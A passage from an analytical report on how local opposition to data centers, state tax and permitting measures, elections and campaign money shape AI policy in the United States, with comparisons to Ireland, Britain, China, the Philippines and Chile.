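where r is the share of planned capacity in places with a pause, m is the share of that capacity that companies build elsewhere in the country at about the same time, and L is the share of national plans that companies have to delay or abandon. If r is 45% and companies move two-thirds of the affected capacity, L is 15%. If they can't move any, it is 45%.

Nobody has measured m. It was probably high when New York acted alone, because Texas and Virginia were still approving projects. It would be lower if Texas and Georgia both imposed a pause, since those two states have about a fifth of the planned sites. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the race for governor of Georgia, campaigned for a pause. Even if both states imposed one, much of the loss could be temporary, because a company can keep its land and wait.

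States can also forbid local governments to limit data centers, as West Virginia did. Congress hasn't passed a similar national law, and voting for one would be difficult for members whose constituents have just approved local limits.

### Tax breaks and electricity rates

Governors often agree on ending data center subsidies even when they disagree about pausing construction. On the day Mills vetoed Maine's pause, she signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that in December a state panel recommended rules that would remove several more incentives developers often seek. In Texas, 23 of the 31 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers.

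In July 2026, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed bills that create a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates and require state approval for some transmission projects that households would help pay for. The bills also end a bonus that utilities received for belonging to the regional grid, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul: Be Like Mikie!* (2026), a press release that urged New York to act too.

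| State | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Executive order pausing state permits at 50 megawatts and above | In force for up to a year from July 14 |
| New York | Legislature's broader pause at 20 megawatts and above | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Maine | Pause until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| Maine | No state business tax incentives for data centers | Signed in April |
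| Texas | Pause on state environmental permits | Lifted in November; new governor promises another |
| Texas | Repeal of sales tax exemption | Bill has 23 Senate supporters; session starts January 12 |
| Virginia | Sales tax exemption | Kept, with a temporary tax on data centers' electricity |
| New Jersey | Separate electricity rates for data centers | Signed in July |

Ending a tax break is politically easier than refusing a project, because the state keeps the money and a town that wants a data center may still get one. These laws probably do little to limit national computing capacity. State incentives are usually small compared with the cost of a hyperscale center, so a company is more likely to pay the tax or choose another state than to cancel its plans.

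### Local interests, party and donors

Mills's veto is the clearest case of a local economic interest outweighing party loyalty. She rejected a bill that almost every legislator in her party supported, to protect a mill town in her home county. But the local interest was unusually simple, involving one site, a recent closure and local officials who all wanted the same thing. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business group, had also asked for the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

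Local economic interests explain New York and Texas less well. Hochul had no large data-center industry to protect in May or punish in July. Public opinion may have persuaded her, or she may have wanted a narrower pause than the one the legislature had just passed. Texas has the second-largest number of planned sites, yet its governor restricted them three months before an election and relented ten days after losing it. The restrictions may also have hurt the industry less than they seemed to. *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026) reports that industry leaders supported the August audit and that people who follow Texas policy doubted it would slow construction.

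Party explains little of what candidates said about data centers. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 found that both parties became much more negative and that Republicans were more negative than Democrats. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, restricted data centers after his Republican opponent called him too friendly to tech companies.

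In 2025, by contrast, House Republicans voted to cut clean-energy tax credits that benefited their own districts, because the cuts were part of their party's main bill. Neither party had a settled position on data centers to enforce, so governors were free to follow voters. But these cases can't show how officials behave when they aren't facing an election, and the Texas reversal suggests some behave quite differently then.

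Donors didn't control the outcome in Texas. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX plans a $24 billion data center in the state, spent about $224 million on Texas politics in the 2026 elections, according to New York Times figures that Mesa cites. About $212 million supported Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, but Democrats won the seat. One of the first permits after Abbott's pause ended was for a gas plant to power the SpaceX project. Companies can benefit from friendly officials even after those officials lose, though this doesn't prove that Musk's money bought the permit.

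### State AI laws and federal preemption

Few local restrictions cover how companies train or test AI models. State legislatures write most of the rules that do, and the industry has spent two years asking Congress to override them.

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators were more divided than the vote suggests, because several supporters of the ban switched sides once they knew they would lose. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, helped lead the effort to remove it. Her state has a large music industry and a law that protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. In this case, a local industry other than data centers affected national AI rules.

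*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans renewed their effort to block state AI laws that November. When that attempt stalled too, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order also called for Congress to pass a national standard. Although the administration wanted faster data-center construction, it exempted state laws on data-center infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms.

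In 2026, supporters of preemption began offering federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

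The election weakened the case for such a trade. On November 20, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, to set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states can exceed. The earlier proposals would have stopped states from going further. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any version of preemption. Some Democrats had feared that Republicans would try to pass their own AI bill before the new Congress meets in January, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

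California shows how a local industry can weaken a state's rules without preventing them. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state relies on taxes from AI shares, so it has good reason to be cautious about regulating the industry. Yet in November 2026 California unveiled much tougher proposals, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs.

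### House districts and Senate seats

Data centers seem well placed to affect control of the House. Allen and Baustin's (2026) Politico analysis, *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*, found data centers planned or under construction in 40 of 69 competitive districts (58%).

But competitive districts don't seem to have more than their share of data center projects. The analysis counted more than 200 in them, or about three per district. Pew counted more than 1,500 planned data centers nationally, or between three and four for each of the 435 districts. The comparison is rough because the counts are from different months and may use different definitions of a project. It suggests that data centers matter in close races because they are being built in so many places, not because companies choose swing districts.

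A few thousand votes can decide such a race. Suppose 300,000 people vote and one party wins by 2 percentage points, or 6,000 votes. If 3,001 of its voters had switched to the other party, it would have lost, because each switch narrows the margin by two. A dispute in one medium-sized town could produce that many switches, but only if residents blamed one party, and in 2026 candidates from both parties were running against data centers.

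Office workers have disproportionately little influence on Congress because many of them live in large, heavily Democratic cities. An extra vote in Manhattan rarely affects which party wins a House seat, though it can matter in a primary.

The Senate further reduces the influence of workers in jobs exposed to AI. California has about 67 times as many people as Wyoming. If 15% of workers in California and 10% in Wyoming have exposed jobs, and similar shares of people work, California has about 100 times as many exposed workers, but each state elects two senators. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block one. The 21 least populous states elect 42 senators and have about 11% of the country's people.

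Giving each state two Senate seats makes it harder to pass a law that mainly protects office workers, but it doesn't give the places that host data centers an equivalent advantage or guarantee a majority for faster construction. Texas, Georgia and Virginia, which have the most planned sites, are all fairly populous and together elect only six senators. The small states also rarely vote together, since they include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and North Dakota. Rural voters oppose nearby data centers about as much as city voters do.

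### What the midterms showed about AI

By mid-November, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda and to investigate both the administration and AI companies. But Hashim, writing the day after the vote, doesn't think AI decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

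Polls support either view, depending on the question. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Mesa. But when a New York Times/Siena poll asked people to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?*. A voter can call AI a major factor when an interviewer mentions it and still care more about prices. The Times/Siena question is therefore better evidence of what decided votes, though the exit poll may be a better guide to what a politician can safely regulate.

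In Ohio, Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown ran an ad that called Republican Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers." Husted had supported tax breaks for data centers as lieutenant governor. The ad shows that Brown's campaign expected the issue to hurt Husted, but an election result can't show whether it did. Many Republicans in Trenton supported a local restriction on data centers, but that doesn't mean they voted against Husted.

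Texas looks like a stronger case because data centers were central to Hinojosa's campaign and she beat a sitting governor, but her win was part of a Democratic swing too large and widespread for data centers to explain. Democrats won the state's Senate race on the same day. They also won in South Carolina, and in Kansas they won their first Senate race since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

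A better test would compare similar districts with and without new projects. If Democrats gained 9 points in districts with projects and 8 in those without, data centers might explain about 1 point of the gain, and the other 8 would be part of the national swing. That 1 point would still have been enough to change the result in a district that Democrats won by half a point.

### Industry and pro-safety campaign groups

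Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million, from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), by October 2026 it had gone a full quarter without a new donation, and groups that favor AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. Building the Future, a related group that supports data centers, spent $400,000 on the South Carolina Senate race.

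Leading the Future lost that race, the only competitive one it took part in, while the pro-safety groups did well. Hashim expects the results to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. That seems plausible, since the fear of a super PAC's spending can influence even members it never spends against.

The results are weaker evidence about whether the money changed votes. One loss is a tiny sample, and nearly any group that opposed Democrats in close races would have done badly. Pro-safety groups may have done well partly because they supported candidates who were already likely to win. Before the election, industry groups had accused them of preparing to take credit for such victories.

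### From opposing buildings to regulating models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the most direct link between local opposition to data centers and national AI rules. Their bill would stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress adopts protections that include AI safety and workers' jobs. Companies couldn't avoid the ban by moving to another state, so those that wanted to build would have a strong reason to accept rules for their models. People who object to a local data center would then be helping to produce AI rules, whether or not they care about those rules.

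Brookings suggests that some people oppose data centers because of wider fears about AI. Tech companies largely control how people encounter the technology, but a data center needs local permits, so opposing one may be the easiest way to act on those fears. However, Annenberg's surveys suggest that fear of AI didn't cause the sharp rise in opposition in 2026.

Most of what officials have offered opponents is also unrelated to AI models. Hinojosa wants licensed union labor, no confidentiality agreements, proof that households won't pay more for power or water, an end to subsidies, and a local say over sites. New York is studying energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. A developer could meet all these demands without changing how anyone trains or tests a model. The promise of union labor could turn some of the industry's critics into supporters of construction,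 leaving a smaller coalition for stricter AI rules.

The laws that states have passed support the same conclusion. California enacted its law for the largest models in September 2025, and New York enacted a similar one that December. Local governments adopted most of their data-center restrictions in 2026, after both laws had been enacted. California and New York also have few of the planned data centers. In Virginia, which has the most data centers, the legislature passed a bill in 2025 to regulate high-risk uses of AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, arguing that it would discourage jobs and investment.

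Officials in both disputes find that jobs argument persuasive, but the disputes affect different workers. Electricians and contractors gain from construction whether or not a state regulates models. A model law might drive away software companies, which was Youngkin's concern. It would protect an analyst's job only if it also covered layoffs or employers' use of AI, but the laws in California and New York mainly address catastrophic harm.

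Trump has used competition with China as an argument against both limits on data centers and safety rules for AI. The leaders of all the major AI companies had called for slower development and federal legislation. Trump responded in September 2026 that only China was happy about opposition to AI and data centers, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). The argument is weak against a single county's refusal, because the company can usually build elsewhere in the United States. It is much stronger against a national moratorium, which could leave the country with less computing capacity. Its strength against safety rules depends on how long they delay a model.

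Those calls are one sign that pressure for model rules comes from more than local anger. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll from the same month in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Trahan's revised bill adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves, a danger that has little to do with water or electric bills.

Hashim expects Congress to approve mandatory testing of the most powerful models in early 2027. Local anger could help such a bill pass by convincing members that voters won't punish them for opposing the industry. With 55 Senate seats, Democrats would need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House to override him. Democrats may also disagree with each other, because they won in very different places (Irwin, Hashim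 and Ford, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026).

A vote on that bill would be the first good test of whether siting disputes affect national rules for AI models. If they do, Republicans whose districts have had large fights over data centers should be more likely to support the bill than Republicans from similar districts that haven't. If those members instead vote for measures to lower electricity costs but against model testing, concessions on data centers will have been enough to satisfy them.

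## How the pattern differs outside the United States

Many American disputes over data centers depend on a county or town's power to refuse a rezoning. In other countries, ministers, national planners or the grid operator often make the final decision. Some of the people most exposed to AI also live in a different country from the companies that might replace them, so no official they can vote for has much control over what happens.

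### Ireland

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. Households used 28% in 2025. Data centers accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in electricity use over that decade. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee heard that data centers could account for about 35% of electricity demand by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

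Such forecasts may be too high. The state-owned grid operator, EirGrid, forecast that data centers would use 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the energy regulator, CRU, but the CSO measured 7.7. Part of the gap could arise because the CSO has to identify data centers by methods such as searching for operators' names.

Irish councils gain from data centers because they collect and keep commercial rates, a tax on business property. In South Dublin, which has several large data centers, rates brought in almost €146 million in 2024, or 43% of budgeted income, according to South Dublin County Council (2025). That total covers every business in the county, so data centers paid only part of it.

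Households across the country may be paying more for electricity as a result. CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026) estimates that data centers cost the average household an extra €360 between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 a year, because their constant demand made gas plants set the wholesale price more often. Two campaign groups commissioned the study, and one of them wants a moratorium. The Irish Examiner's *Green Party calls for data centres to be taxed* includes a claim that the €360 covered the last five years, which would make the annual cost almost twice as high.

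The regulator's chair, Fergal Mulligan, denies that households bear a "disproportionate brunt" and says data centers pay their fair share of network charges, according to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. Both sides could be right, because the study estimates the effect on wholesale prices, while network charges pay for the grid.

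The people who manage the grid, not voters, imposed the strongest restriction. In November 2021 the regulator told grid operators to connect a data center only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The rules were strict enough to amount to a moratorium, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. EirGrid's unofficial moratorium in Dublin was due to last until at least 2028, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Vantage loses appeal to overturn data center planning permission in Dublin*. About a dozen data centers got approval to connect to the gas network instead, before the government stopped that too.

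The regulator has since adopted a policy that lets a data center connect if it provides enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its maximum demand. The data center must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from new renewable projects in Ireland, and has six years to get them running. These terms are much stricter than Ohio's, which require minimum payments but don't require data centers to add any power.

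Irish councils make the first decision on planning permission, but a national commission, An Coimisiún Pleanála, can reverse it. South Dublin rejected two data centers in July 2023, and the developer, EdgeConneX, appealed. The company argued that judging the grid's capacity wasn't the council's job, and the commission approved the project (McCárthaigh, *Data centre operator successfully challenges decision to refuse it planning permission*). South Dublin also rejected a Google data center because the grid lacked capacity (Deegan, *Google Ireland data centre refused planning permission due to insufficient capacity*), but the commission approved it in September 2026 (The Irish Times, *Google wins planning permission for Dublin data centre extension*, 2026).

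The commission can also side with objectors. In the same month, it overturned planning permission for a data center in County Mayo because of climate concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). The American developer had chosen Mayo because electricity was scarce around Dublin. Restrictions in the capital had therefore pushed the project toward a rural county, much as opposition in St. Charles, Missouri, seems to have pushed another toward Festus.

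People who commented on an Irish planning application can generally appeal an approval, so a few objectors can delay a very large project. Up to ten appeals stalled a €1 billion data center campus in Westmeath, according to The Irish Times' *Plans for €1bn Westmeath data centre stalled* (2026). Some of the objections resemble those raised in rural America. In October 2026, Waterford's council rejected data centers in Kilmeaden because the village would lose its character, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres plan in Co Waterford refused planning permission after backlash* (2026).

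### Growth zones in Britain

The British government designates "AI growth zones," where it tries to speed up planning and grid connections for data centers. It named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025 and later added others in North East England, Wales and Scotland. Local authorities and developers applied for the status, so the zones are mostly in places where officials already wanted the investment.

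Some of these places have lost older industries or missed out on promised new ones. The zone in North East England includes a site near Blyth where a company planned a battery factory but collapsed before building it. The government said this zone could create up to 5,000 jobs. If American experience is a guide, many of them will be temporary construction jobs.

The government has also promised cheaper electricity for data centers in zones in Scotland and northern England, where wind farms often produce more power than the grid can carry south. The discount should cost other customers little if the power would otherwise go to waste, but more if the data centers also need power when the wind is weak.

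A British council can refuse a data center, but the developer can appeal and ministers can make the final decision. Objectors cannot appeal an approval and have to challenge it in court. In 2025 ministers approved a data center at Iver, west of London, that the local council had rejected. Campaign groups sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that its approval was legally flawed.

Central control over the grid is growing too. Since December 2025, ministers and the energy regulator, Ofgem, have had temporary powers to push through changes to grid connections, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). A council that opposes a project can still delay it, but it has less control than an American county that refuses to rezone the land.

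### Planned computing hubs in inland China

In 2022 China's central government began a program to build data centers in inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, which have more land and cheaper energy than the coast. Companies in eastern cities can send computing work there if it doesn't need an instant response.

The inland regions gain construction work, electricity sales and some tax revenue, while most of the companies that use the computers are elsewhere. In 2025 some regional governments offered subsidies that could cut a data center's electricity bill by up to half if it used Chinese-made chips. Some of these regions are also very dry, so cooling can compete with farms and households for water.

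In China, residents can't vote out the officials who approve a data center, though they can petition them, and large protests have stopped chemical plants. Planners in Beijing have been the main check so far. By 2025 so many data centers were underused that the central government was tightening its control over new ones and planning a network to sell the spare capacity. The lack of well-known local campaigns isn't good evidence that residents approve, because the authorities censor the news and limit protest.

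### Outsourced office work in the Philippines

About 1.9 million Filipinos worked in call centers and other outsourced office jobs in 2025, and the industry earned about $40 billion, largely from American clients. The jobs are concentrated in Manila and a few other cities, where they also support landlords, as well as restaurants and transport that run at night because staff work American hours.

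If an American bank replaces its call center in Cebu with AI, the savings go to the bank, its customers and its AI supplier, while Cebu loses the wages. Filipinos can't contest that decision at a zoning hearing. The Philippine government can pay for retraining or try to attract other work, but it can't require a foreign company to renew a contract.

The Philippine industry was still adding jobs in 2025, though large losses remain a risk. AI could also help agents handle more complicated work. India's outsourcing industry depends more on software engineers. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, said in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, but its chief executive blamed mismatched skills, not AI.

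American efforts to protect workers from AI could also hurt workers abroad. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 treats overseas call-center agents, such as those in the Philippines, as the same kind of threat as chatbots. It would make companies tell callers when they are talking to either one, and transfer them to a person in the United States on request.

### Copper mining in Chile

Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper, more than half of it in the northern region of Antofagasta. Data centers add to demand for copper, so Chile can gain from AI even with few AI companies. The money goes to mine owners, workers and the national government, which owns Codelco, one of the largest producers. A royalty law that took effect in 2024 was also expected to send about $450 million a year to regions and municipalities, including many without a mine.

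The dust, waste and demand for water are concentrated near the mines. National and regional environmental authorities decide whether a mine can go ahead, and courts can review their decisions. But someone who objects to a copper mine has little reason to care about rules for AI models, since most copper has other uses.

Data centers have caused a more direct conflict. Residents of Cerrillos, in the Santiago area, objected to the amount of water that a planned Google data center would use during a long drought. After an environmental court ordered officials to reconsider the project's approval in 2024, Google abandoned the original plan and said it would start again with air cooling. Water use was also the main complaint in Box Elder County, Utah, where the laws and politics are very different.

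### What politicians in 33 parliaments propose

National politicians mostly want more AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 and found 5,317 that discussed AI and work. They used an AI model to classify the responses each speaker proposed and checked a sample by hand. The percentages in the table are shares of all responses mentioned in the 5,317 speeches.

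| Response | Share | Examples | Where it was most common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption and investment | 55.2% | Help for companies, AI infrastructure | Mainstream and radical right, liberals |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker protections, moratoria | Radical left |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, AI skills | Similar across parties |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income | Left |

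Social democrats also leaned toward adoption, and greens were evenly divided between adoption and regulation. The radical right agreed with the mainstream right, although European workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties' leaders find it easier to talk about national competitiveness than about workplace rules. A French or German clerk who fears AI could therefore vote for a party that wants companies to adopt it faster.

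Even the speeches about regulation were often about something other than jobs. Copyright and protection for creative and media work made up 36% of the regulation category, while safeguards against job loss made up 27%, or only about 6% of all the proposed responses.

Speeches show which positions parties are willing to defend in public, but they don't reliably predict the laws a country will pass. Coalition partners, courts, unions and employers all affect what becomes law. Parties in government were more favorable to adoption than parties in opposition, so a party that demands limits today might want fewer once it is in office. Compensation can also arrive with little warning. The British government paid the wages of millions of private companies' workers in 2020, though few politicians had been talking about doing so in 2019.

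The study also covers only debates about work, which made up about 0.4% of the speeches, so it can't show how much national politicians care about electricity bills or where data centers go. Chile's parliament was among those that most often described AI as a threat to workers, but the study doesn't link this to mining. It didn't include China or the Philippines.

### Work and fear of AI in Britain

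Compensation may not satisfy people even if governments offer it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. About one in five said they wouldn't leave their job even for a guaranteed income 20% higher than their pay. Only 26% of the workers Jacobs could classify valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The income question was hypothetical, but the results suggest that a check wouldn't replace everything people lose with a job.

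About 1,500 of the British workers also answered questions about politics. Those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. Expecting AI to replace one's own job had no clear relationship with that belief or, across the four countries, with planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Jacobs points out that the survey can't show which came first, since people who already distrust the system may expect AI to make things worse.

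Jacobs's study maps AI fears and the 2024 election results in nine English regions, using 1,585 respondents, or about 176 per region. It is not evidence that fear of AI changes how parts of Britain vote. Its main correlation, 0.645, is between respondents' voting intentions and the actual vote for right-wing parties, which measures how well the survey represents each region's politics and doesn't involve AI. With only nine regions, a correlation has to be about 0.67 or higher to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study could miss even a fairly strong link between AI fears and votes. Each region also combines very different labor markets.

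### Vetoes, taxes and elections

| Country | Who can stop a project | Tax revenue that stays local | National elections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Often a county or city | Property tax, unless exempted | Single-member House districts; two senators per state |
| Ireland | Grid operators, national planning commission | Commercial rates | Proportional, in multi-seat districts |
| Britain | Councils at first, then ministers or courts | In England, roughly half of business rates | Single-member districts |
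| China | Central and regional officials | Part of value-added and corporate income taxes | No competitive elections |
| Chile | Environmental authorities and courts | Part of the mining royalty | Proportional, in multi-seat districts |
| Philippines | Nobody local, if a foreign client automates | Some business taxes | House districts and party lists; senators elected nationwide |

Local tax revenue doesn't explain resistance well. South Dublin keeps its commercial rates and depends heavily on them, but its council still refused two developers. Festus residents also fought the project there despite the promised revenue.

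Electoral systems explain even less about disputes over sites. Britain and the United States both elect legislators from single-member districts, yet American localities have much more power to refuse a project. Ireland and Chile use proportional systems, and both have had serious disputes. Electoral rules may matter more for office workers' political influence. Filipino senators are elected nationwide, so a call-center worker in Manila has as much influence on a Senate race as a farmer. The American Senate gives voters in large states much less weight than voters in small ones.

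The power to refuse or appeal is the best explanation of the three. In Ireland, objectors can appeal an approval to the planning commission, as they did in Westmeath. In Britain, they must find a legal error and have enough money to sue. Chinese residents have neither a local vote nor a reliable way to challenge the government in court, and few of their objections become public.

But this explains what happens to opposition better than how many people are opposed. People may not organize if they have no chance of winning, so a weak veto can make them look more content than they are. Ireland's most important restriction also began with a shortage of capacity on its small grid, which might have forced a pause under almost any system of local government.

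The explanation is therefore plausible but not well established. The countries were chosen for their differences, and they also differ in wealth, press freedom and spare electricity. West Virginia may provide a cleaner test, because it took away its counties' power to limit data centers while neighboring states did not. If projects there are still delayed as long as similar ones across the border, local vetoes matter less than the comparison between countries suggests.
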